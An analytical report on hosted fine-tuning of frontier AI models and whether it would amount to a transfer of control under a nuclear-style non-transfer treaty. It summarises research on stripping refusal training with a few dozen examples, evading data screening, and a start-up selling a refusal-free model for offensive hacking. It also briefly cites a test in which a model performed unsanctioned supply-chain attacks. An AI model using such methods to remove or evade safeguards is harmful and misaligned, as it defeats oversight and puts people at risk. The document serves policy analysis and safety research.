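# Fine-tuning access and the transfer of control over a frontier AI model

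## What is hosted fine-tuning, and why might it count as a transfer?

Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which an AI company retrains one of its models to a customer's specifications. The training runs on the company's or a cloud partner's servers, and the customer then uses the altered model over the internet. Businesses mostly buy it for routine work. Google Cloud, for example, suggests using it to write chat summaries that replace people's names with numbered labels.

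If states ever agree not to transfer their most capable AI models to others, the question will arise whether hosted fine-tuning counts as a transfer. An obvious template for such an agreement is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), in which nuclear-armed states promise not to transfer their weapons or control over them. A similar promise for AI, a non-transfer clause, would clearly cover a company that sent a copy of its best model abroad, but it is much less clear whether it would cover a company that kept the model at home and retrained it for a foreign customer.

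### Weights, refusals and filters

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each unit in a neural network acts on the next. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's output with the output it should have given and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for use. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training that continues training an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples or rewards. A customer who fine-tunes a leading model therefore starts from a finished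 system that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it as they like. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", and they cannot recall the copies afterwards. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or with cloud partners, and outsiders use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with weights, data and code and no restrictions. Fine-tuning through an API is the fourth level, which they class as closed, and the last before the weights can be downloaded.

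Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. What it learns from this training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned; Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards "baked into the model parameters". The provider can also add safeguards in separate software: filters that check each request and answer, and monitors that look for signs of misuse across an account.

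Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can erode refusal training, but it cannot alter a filter, which is a separate program that the provider runs. A person who downloads an open-weight model can avoid both protections by retraining the model and not installing the filter. A customer of a hosted service can change only the weights, so the filter still applies.

### A job from upload to use

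The customer first chooses a base model and prepares training material. There are three common kinds of job. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts with the answers it wants, and the model learns to produce similar answers. In preference-based fine-tuning, the customer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

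OpenAI's customer guides show how hosted fine-tuning works, although OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and is winding it down. *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. *Direct preference optimization* describes a preference-based version in which the customer can also set a number called beta, between 0 and 2. The lower the beta, the further the customer's preferences can move the new model from its earlier behaviour. The customer therefore chooses the direction of the change and has some control over its size.

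OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the platform draws several answers to each prompt, runs the customer's grader on them, shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well, and repeats. This kind of training strengthens what a model can already sometimes do. If the model never succeeds at a task, there is no good answer to reward. Because frontier models can already do so much, this limit is less reassuring to a treaty drafter than it would be for weaker models.

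The provider screens the upload before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the GPT-4 generation of models, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data contain too much of any of these, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the category. OpenAI automatically screens the data for a reinforcement job when the job begins.

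The provider then trains the model. OpenAI tells customers that it uses the data they upload "to update the model's weights". The customer decides what the model should learn but doesn't need to see the weights, because the provider's machines make the change.

The provider need not store a whole new model for each job either. It can store an adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds the changes and works only together with the base model. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, and the arithmetic shows why it is cheap. Take one block of the base model's weights, a square table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Training leaves W alone and learns two thin tables instead: B, with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplied together they make a table the same size as W, and the altered model computes with

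W + BA

in place of W. If r is 8, the two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers between them, about 0.4% of the block. A provider can thus keep one copy of the base model and attach a different adapter for each customer. Google Cloud lets customers pick the adapter size themselves (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 for its older Gemini 2.5 Flash model) and stores the tuned model in the cloud region where they choose to run the job.

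This makes it hard to say what is transferred. The part that the customer ordered is tiny and useless without the rest of the model, which carries the abilities and which every other customer also uses.

OpenAI and Microsoft also check the model itself after training. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, each with a pass mark, and blocks it from use if too many of its answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and records a single verdict, deployable or not deployable. Neither company's list has a category for biological weapons or for breaking into computer networks, though OpenAI's category for advice on illicit acts comes closest. These lists serve to keep a commercial chatbot presentable, and checks under a treaty would have to cover other things.

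A model that passes gets an ID. The customer puts that ID in its requests and otherwise uses the tuned model as it would the ordinary one. Each request still goes to the provider's servers, which send back the answer. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft filters requests and answers in real time for both base and fine-tuned models. It also looks for patterns of abuse and can suspend an account.

### The item and control over it

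Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), commits each nuclear-weapon state "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". It also prohibits transferring "control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly".

So a state is prohibited both from handing over the weapon and from handing over control of it, even if the weapon never moves. The drafters needed both prohibitions because one state can possess a weapon that another controls. A state could station a warhead on an ally's soil and keep the power to fire it. It could also leave a warhead in its own bunker and give an ally the power to fire it, which a ban on handing over the weapon would not cover.

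Three other features of the text matter for anyone who wants to copy it. The ban on transfer covers "any recipient whatsoever", so it applies to a company, or to a friendly government that already has nuclear weapons, as much as to an enemy. Article I also includes a promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them, which covers more kinds of conduct than the ban on transfer but fewer recipients. And the treaty does not define "control", which left room for argument, especially about American weapons in Europe. NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT*, a collection of documents from the talks, describes the United States and the Soviet Union settling on text that would accommodate the alliance's arrangements.

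Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive the weapons or control over them. A similar AI clause prohibiting both transfer and receipt would bind the customer's government as well as the provider's.

The NPT bans the transfer of nuclear weapons outright, but Article III allows a state to supply nuclear material, and the special equipment for processing it, to a country without nuclear weapons for peaceful purposes if international safeguards apply. (In nuclear treaties "safeguards" means inspection and accounting, while in AI it means measures against misuse.) Anyone drafting an AI version would have to decide whether hosted fine-tuning is more like a weapon or more like the material and equipment a state might use to make one.

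### A customer who never holds the weights

Suppose a company in one country sells hosted fine-tuning for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and the company's government has accepted a clause copied from Article I. A customer in another country uploads a few dozen examples that look harmless and pass the screen. The company trains an adapter, the tuned model passes its test, and the customer receives an ID. The customer now has a version of the model that answers requests the ordinary version declines.

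Parts of this scenario have already happened. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than today's. Fine-tuning it on 10 examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with many requests it would otherwise have refused.

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer may send a small file of examples across a border and get answers back from the tuned model. The weights do not move, so on any ordinary reading the provider has not transferred the model. Whether it has transferred control is harder to say. The customer decides how the tuned version behaves, and nobody else can use it. But the customer cannot copy it or move it to another machine, and loses it if the provider closes the account. For some of the models Microsoft hosts, its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model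 catalog* says that the tuned model "can't be downloaded" but is "available exclusively for your use".

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting and halting it. This definition does not settle who controls the model in the example, where the customer has adjusted it and the provider can halt it. The definition concerns people's control over AI systems, where one party usually has both powers.

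Stanford HAI focused on danger rather than the model's location when it argued in 2024 that fine-tuning through an API brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one, and that policymakers should worry less about the distinction. This is a reasonable point about risk, but it does not show that the customer has control of the model. A person who gets past a model's refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, a "jailbreak", also obtains answers the developer meant to withhold, yet hardly anyone would say that the developer had transferred the model to them. The case for calling fine-tuning a transfer is stronger, because the change lasts and the provider itself carries it out, but it is hard to say whether these differences are enough.

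The example raises two questions. The first is whether a customer in this position has effective control of the model, in a sense that a treaty could use. The second is whether a non-transfer clause should apply to possession of the weights or to the right to modify a model, wherever its weights are. Answering one does not settle the other. States could decide that the customer lacks control and still restrict the service because they fear what customers might do with it. They could also decide that the customer has control but leave the service unrestricted, reasoning that a rule broad enough to cover the dangerous customer would also cover the one with the chat summaries.

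## Which frontier models can outsiders fine-tune today, and what do they receive?

Fine-tuning the leading closed models has become harder for outsiders over the past year, and the closed models they can still tune are mostly old or small. Meanwhile, the market for tuning open-weight models has grown, and some of those models come close to the best closed ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared eight developers in late 2025. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai published the weights of their best models, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba did not. The institute listed fine-tuning services for only three of those five. OpenAI's best model was GPT-5, but its customers could tune only the older GPT-4.1 family and a small reasoning model, o4-mini. Anthropic's best was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its customers could tune only Claude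 3 Haiku. Google's customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the institute chose to represent the company.

### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI has since decided to stop offering fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it stopped accepting new jobs from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI will keep running existing tuned models until it retires their base models.

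For some customers, that last promise held for only a few months. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and all its tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer noted that o4-mini was the only model customers could use for reinforcement fine-tuning, and asked whether the money spent on tuning a model would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base. In practice it would be, because the customer has no copy of the tuned model to run elsewhere.

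OpenAI gave commercial reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning. In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", so it saw fewer uses that need fine-tuning. OpenAI also confirmed that it would add no new models to the service while winding it down.

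Sawers also reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, thinks customers have split into two groups. A few specialist companies train models more than ever, with their own machine-learning teams and reinforcement learning on their own products. Everyone else has stopped retraining and works on the prompts and tools around the model. If Voss is right, a treaty restricting fine-tuning would inconvenience fewer ordinary businesses now than in 2024. The customers it did affect would be the ones most able to make large changes to a model.

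### GPT-5 by invitation

OpenAI's models are also available on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the wind-down dates do not apply. As of June 2026, Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. It also offered it for GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model that any outsider could tune, but only to customers it invited case by case.

An invited customer has a good deal of freedom. The grader can compare text with a known answer, get a score from another model, or run the customer's own Python code. The code runs for up to two minutes on Microsoft's machines without network access. It can use standard chemistry and biology software, which suggests that Microsoft expects some scientific customers. Microsoft is also testing graders that run on a remote server. It would see the answers sent to these graders and the scores returned, but not necessarily how the customer produced the scores. A job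 pauses automatically once it has cost $5,000. The customer can then resume it with no further spending limit, so the pause protects budgets but does little to limit the amount of training.

Under Microsoft's retirement schedule, also from June, existing customers can keep training GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and can use the results until October 2027. New customers could start only until the base models retired in October 2026. A tuned o4-mini on Azure can therefore outlast one on OpenAI's platform by about a year. Microsoft has been extending these periods. In February, it planned to stop running tuned GPT-4o models in March 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). A government that wanted to end a fine-tuning service would have to bind every company that hosts the model, because the others can continue after the developer withdraws.

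Customers are also getting more control over training. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a public preview of "Programmed Training" on 24 November, in which customers write the training loop and Microsoft supplies the chips. The training loop is the program that determines what data the model gets, how the model is scored and when its weights change. If Microsoft or another company offered this for a closed frontier model, customers could do far more than upload a file of examples.

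### Gemini and Claude

Google still sells fine-tuning to anyone with a cloud account. Google Cloud documents both supervised fine-tuning (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*) and preference tuning (*About preference tuning for Gemini models*).

New Gemini models have reached these services late. In April 2026, a customer running a business service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to plan a move to the new generation. Google planned to shut down 2.5 Pro in June, and the customer could not yet tune any Gemini 3 model. In June, an automated summary of Google's documentation on the site streamingmeme listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as tunable, along with the 2.5 Pro and Flash models. The summary is weak evidence for any single model, but it fits the customer's complaint,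 because the newer models are from Google's smaller and cheaper lines and the only Pro model is still 2.5.

Anthropic's offer is narrower. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic offered only supervised fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic's models could still be fine-tuned there, but did not say which ones. Microsoft also sells access to Claude. Its June schedule lists eight Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, but no fine-tuned versions.

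The lag behind the strongest closed models is therefore about a year at best. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. According to Brady's update for September 2026, Microsoft was selling access to GPT-6.1 Sol by that month. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 in between. The lag for Claude is more than two years, since Claude 3 Haiku came out in early 2024.

A non-transfer clause that covered only the most capable models of the day would exclude most of the fine-tuning now on sale. But GPT-5 is as capable in late 2026 as it was in August 2025, when it was OpenAI's flagship. Drafters would have to say when, if ever, a model stops being covered because better ones exist.

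### Services that tune open-weight models

Customers can fine-tune recent open-weight models through companies that rent out the computing power. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, runs one such service, called Tinker. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the service launched in October 2025 with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, including models from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. The largest have about a trillion parameters (individual weights). Several models could be tuned on the day their developers released them.

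Tinker gives the customer four commands: generate text from the model, calculate how the weights should change to reduce the error on a batch of examples, make that change, and save the result. The customer's own program controls when to issue each command, which data to send and how to measure error, while Thinking Machines Lab manages the chips and stores the saved versions. Because the provider need not receive a complete training file before the work begins, the data is harder to screen than an ordinary upload.

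Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a similar division of labour for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, in which the customer writes the training loop and Together runs the hardware. Together also sells a simpler service in which it manages the whole job. Google offers a managed service for some open-weight models too, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a choice between training an adapter and changing all the weights.

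Providers are clearer about what customers own than about what they can download. Together AI promises "custom models you own", and Thinking Machines Lab says that all customer content on Tinker belongs to the customer, but neither promise by itself gives the customer a right to download the tuned weights. If the base model is open-weight, though, withholding the tuned weights would achieve little, because the customer could download the base model, rent chips elsewhere and repeat the training with the same data and code.

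Many people lack the hardware to do this alone. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for running Z.ai's latest model at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Hosted services supply the hardware, so they widen access even to models that are free to download.

GLM-5.3 also shows how strong a freely modifiable model can be. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, presented it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more hardening first. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software, Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. It trailed both by a wider margin at turning flaws into working attacks. Those two closed models are much newer than the closed models outsiders can tune, so an open-weight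 model may well be the best starting point for someone who wants to modify a model for this kind of security work.

### A model sold without its refusals

Within a week of that release, a start-up was selling a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. SUN MEDIA (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, reported on 3 September that the company marketed it for offensive hacking, security testing and testing AI agents. It was aimed at developers annoyed by the caution of mainstream models such as Fable 5. The company says the altered model keeps the original's reasoning and programming ability. The company still blocks text about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

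Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were building a business on dangerous capabilities without oversight. SUN MEDIA notes that the US government's voluntary pre-release safety checks do not cover open models, and no federal policy requires developers to build in specific safeguards.

Mills (2026), writing for Auton AI News, describes the product as a hosted service. Buyers don't need a copy of the weights or the ability to change them, because the seller has already modified the model. A ban on giving customers modification rights would not apply to this sale, though a separate rule could prohibit the seller from offering the service.

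### Who holds what

The table sets out the custody arrangements. "Adapter" here includes any other file that stores a customer's changes.

| Kind of service | Who holds the base weights? | Who holds the adapter? | Who runs the model? | Who can see its use? | Who can end access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model tuned by its developer (OpenAI, Google) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
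| Closed model tuned on a partner's cloud (GPT-5 on Azure, Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock) | Developer and cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Open-weight model tuned on rented machines (Tinker, Together) | Anyone who downloads them | Service company, on the customer's behalf | Service company | Service company | Service company, but the customer can start again elsewhere |
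| Open-weight model sold with refusals removed | Anyone, for the original; the seller, for the altered version | No separate adapter needed | Seller | Seller | Seller, for its own version only |
| Open-weight model downloaded and tuned at home (GLM-5.3) | The user, and anyone else who downloads them | The user | The user | The user | Nobody |

According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in company policies, OpenAI promises customers exclusive use of their tuned models, as Microsoft does. Google Cloud also lets customers protect a tuning job with an encryption key they manage, though the key is stored in Google's own key service.

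Customers can also choose how to deploy their fine-tuned models. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* (2026) introduced a preview in which a single customer can attach several adapters to one base model on Microsoft-managed machines.

For a treaty, the most awkward of these powers is the ability to copy a tuned model from one Azure cloud region to another. Cloud regions are groups of data centres, often in different countries. Microsoft lets customers make these copies within the same organisation's account, then train and use them independently. A customer who has never held the weights can therefore put a tuned model on Microsoft's servers abroad. A treaty clause limited to transfers between companies would not cover this. Extending the clause to every cross-border transfer would also cover a multinational moving its customer-service bot closer to its users.

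## How little training removes a model's refusals, and what does the customer gain?

In published tests, ten to a hundred training examples have usually been enough to make a model answer many of the harmful requests it previously refused. The training can take minutes and cost less than a dollar. The customer's gain varies much more because it depends on the model's knowledge and abilities before retraining.

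### Ten examples and twenty cents

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM overrode guardrails in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, for about $0.20. Ten examples also overrode many of the guardrails in Meta's downloadable Llama-2-Chat. The retrained models also answered kinds of request they hadn't been trained on. Stanford HAI gives instructions for building a bomb and code for malware as examples.

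The researchers then fine-tuned the models on popular, harmless data sets. This also weakened the guardrails, though by less. A company that only wants tidier chat summaries may therefore end up with a less cautious model without noticing. A treaty clause that treated every loss of refusals as a transfer of control would cover such customers, even though they never wanted the control.

Other groups soon got similar results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, summarises several of them. One group undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2-Chat model, with 70 billion parameters, for under $200 of computing. Another needed about a hundred examples, and a third removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. The paper concludes from this work that removal is far cheaper when the weights are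 public.

Stanford HAI took the different view that removing refusals is just as easy and affordable for closed models. The prices above don't support the claim that public weights make it far cheaper, although they come from models of different sizes. A customer who tunes a hosted model also needs no hardware and little skill. The bigger difference is that nobody can undo the removal once the weights are public, whereas a provider can delete a tuned model from its own servers.

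### Tests on newer and hardened models

Developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed training methods that suppress harmful abilities and are meant to survive tampering. It found that a few dozen examples could undo these safeguards within minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in an update on technical safeguards, put the number of examples at fewer than 100.

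The institute's figure is for methods designed to resist tampering, though Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites it as if it described safeguards in general. The correct reading is more worrying, because ordinary refusal training is presumably no harder to remove.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence, testing nine ways of tampering with each of 21 open-weight models. Eight of the methods retrained the weights, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal signals while it was running. For each model and method, the researchers tried 40 variations of settings such as how fast and how long to train, roughly 7,500 attempts in all, because an attacker would also keep trying until something worked.

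The researchers scored the results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic judge. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The researchers also tested each model on MMLU-Pro, which measures general knowledge and reasoning, and counted an attack only if the model's score fell by no more than 10%. Without this condition, an attack that ruined the model could look successful. In one case, Qwen3-8B became very compliant, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

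For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 without much loss of ability. Among ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, worked about as well as changing all the model's weights, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82. Limiting customers to adapters, which make hosted fine-tuning cheap, therefore does not by itself protect the model's refusals.

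Larger models were not more resistant either. With 64 harmful examples, Hossain and colleagues got Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families under the same kind of attack. These runs were preliminary, and a 70-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the largest open-weight models.

The 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. One of these, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the hardening had badly damaged the model, which scored about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

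The defences did better against a weak attack, which was limited to 64 training steps and a much smaller amount of harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This result may be relevant to a company that runs customers' fine-tuning jobs and can limit them, but the company can't enforce those limits on someone who has downloaded the weights.

Inventors' claims about how well their own defences resist tampering deserve some suspicion. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones resist several hundred steps.

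Providers of closed models add another protection by screening the training data. In the peer-reviewed paper *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) still got past the models' safeguards, with success rates of 57% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 72% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 reward for reporting the vulnerability, and Anthropic acknowledged it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a slightly more hopeful trend, with major developers now using some tamper-resistance techniques in their releases. But it reports that nobody can yet reliably measure how well safeguards would hold against real attackers.

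### Why such small runs work

Ten examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry or programming. They work because the model learned these subjects in pre-training, and refusal training left that knowledge in place. Refusal training adds something closer to a habit of recognising a certain kind of request and declining it. This one habit covers a vast number of requests, so weakening it affects all of them, including those on subjects absent from the new training data.

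The 2023 results fit this explanation. Stanford HAI concluded that fine-tuning removed guardrails and exposed bad behaviour the models already had, and did not seem to add any new bad behaviour.

Experiments that delete parts of a model without training it provide more direct evidence. According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), researchers have removed refusals by deleting some neurons or small components of the weights. Deleting parts of a model cannot teach it how to make a weapon, so if it can explain this afterwards, it must have been able to before.

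Unlearning, which tries to make a finished model forget dangerous material, has run into the same problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes findings that unlearning hides the knowledge rather than removing it. Researchers defeated some of the best methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, which is again too few to teach the model the subject from scratch.

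Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety group, measured knowledge and refusal separately in Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, they describe giving the models multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry and then open questions on the more dangerous topics. After removing the refusals, they found that the models knew as much as before or slightly more, and that they now answered most of the dangerous questions. The researchers combined the two measurements in a simple product:

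effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a large model can correctly answer 80% of the questions but responds to only 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective capability is 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.04. If someone removes the refusals and it responds to 95%, the figure rises to 0.76. At the same response rates, a small model that can correctly answer 40% of the questions would go from 0.02 to 0.38. Both models were nearly harmless by this measure while they refused, but removing the refusals increased the large model's effective capability by twice as much.

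The real Llama models followed this pattern. The gap between the refusing version and the version with its refusals removed widened with model size, because the larger models contained more knowledge. The same fine-tuning therefore becomes more dangerous as the base model improves.

### Models that never learned the dangerous material

If refusals only hide knowledge a model already has, a model that never learned it should be much harder to make dangerous. The AI Security Institute tested this with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

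The team filtered the training data before pre-training began, using lists of keywords and a program trained to recognise high-risk content. As the University of Oxford (2025) describes, this removed 8–9% of the data. The team then trained models from scratch on the remainder and tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted more than 300 million tokens of targeted fine-tuning. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

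This is far more training data than the amounts above. If each of the 64 examples that Hossain and colleagues gave their larger models were 500 tokens long, the set would total 32,000 tokens. The filtered models withstood about 9,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured different things, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. The institute estimates that filtering can be over ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training.

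The result supports the explanation quite strongly. A handful of examples will make a model output knowledge it already has, but the attacker has to supply any knowledge the model lacks.

However, filtering may remove some of a model's useful abilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though the institute found no significant loss in its own models. A capable model can also learn from its prompt. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that users can restore unlearned knowledge this way, and the same should apply to filtered models. Someone who already has the missing documents could paste them in, but a customer with ten examples and no expertise would struggle to find them.

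Filtering training data also looks better suited to some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. Hacking skills are harder to leave out because they overlap heavily with ordinary programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Developers will probably have to keep relying on refusals and on filters around the model to guard against cyberattacks.

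### What the customer gains

Removing a model's refusals gives the customer access to abilities that the developer has already trained into it. This is why it takes so little training, and why the customer gains only abilities the model already had.

To add a new ability, the customer needs good training material or a reliable way of scoring answers, and probably a much longer run than removing refusals takes. Some customers have these things, and reinforcement fine-tuning is designed for them. But the evidence that small runs remove refusals does not show that they also make a model better at biology.

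OpenAI tested how dangerous hostile fine-tuning could make gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. The company has plenty of expertise and made a determined effort, but it reported that the tuned versions did not reach its high capability thresholds, the levels at which it considers a model seriously dangerous. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the models were well short of today's best. Still, the result suggests that an attacker's choice of base model matters more than their skill at retraining it.

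*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) argues that releasing any model that outsiders can fine-tune amounts to also releasing its "evil twin", until someone invents safeguards that survive tampering. This seems about right for a model that anyone can download, but it overstates what the customer gains from a hosted model, because the fine-tuned version stays on the provider's machines, behind the provider's filters and account checks.

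For treaty purposes, it would be more accurate to say that the customer gets a version of somebody else's model that refuses fewer requests. The value of this version depends on the model and the remaining filters. It depends little on the amount of training, so a rule triggered only by large training runs would miss this kind of fine-tuning.

### GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) shows how much a current model can do when its protections are off. It covers three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company with good security. The institute's earlier ranges contained a weakness for the models to find, but the designers planted none in this one.

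*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time.

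Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also tested a version from before the public release. A real company with alert staff would be a harder target. Even so, without safeguards, almost anyone could afford an attack of this kind at $168.

It is less clear how much of this the models' refusals prevent. The institute tested the models "with cyber safeguards disabled", which might refer to the refusals inside the model, the separate filters around it, or both. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the institute switched off the "cyber classifiers", programs designed to block unsanctioned activity. If the Zero Energy test used the same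 arrangement, its results would mostly show what the filters prevent.

Fine-tuning weakens only the refusals, so the cyber-range result is best read as an upper limit. It shows what a customer might get from GPT-6.2 Astra if fine-tuning removed the refusals and the filters also failed.

The refusals are part of the protection, which OpenAI describes as having several layers. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure resistance to cleverly worded prompts, but a model that resists such prompts can still lose its refusals when someone changes its weights.

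The institute also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off, and it never broke into Zero Energy. GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model that outsiders could fine-tune in June, is older still. A customer who removed all of GPT-5's refusals would probably not have a system that could break into a network like Zero Energy, unless further training also made it much better at hacking.

The danger from today's hosted fine-tuning is therefore much smaller than the Astra results might suggest. It would grow quickly if a provider let customers fine-tune its newest models, as OpenAI did with some of its earlier ones.

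### Old models and benchmark scores

Most of the hosted tests used models that are now old or retired, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. None of the experiments above covered Google's newer Gemini models or tried to remove GPT-5's refusals through Microsoft's invitation-only service, where the screening and the choice of customers may be stricter.

The open-weight evidence is more recent, but Hossain and colleagues worked mostly with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest models on rental services such as Tinker have about a trillion. Size alone is unlikely to protect refusals at that scale, given the results at 32 and 70 billion, but researchers should check.

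The start-up that sells GLM-5.3 without its refusals has partly filled this gap. It was selling its version within about a week, although Z.ai had hardened the model before releasing the weights. This is one case, and only the seller vouches for the altered model's abilities, but it is the best available sign that a large, current model's refusals are not much harder to remove than those of the small models tested in the laboratory.

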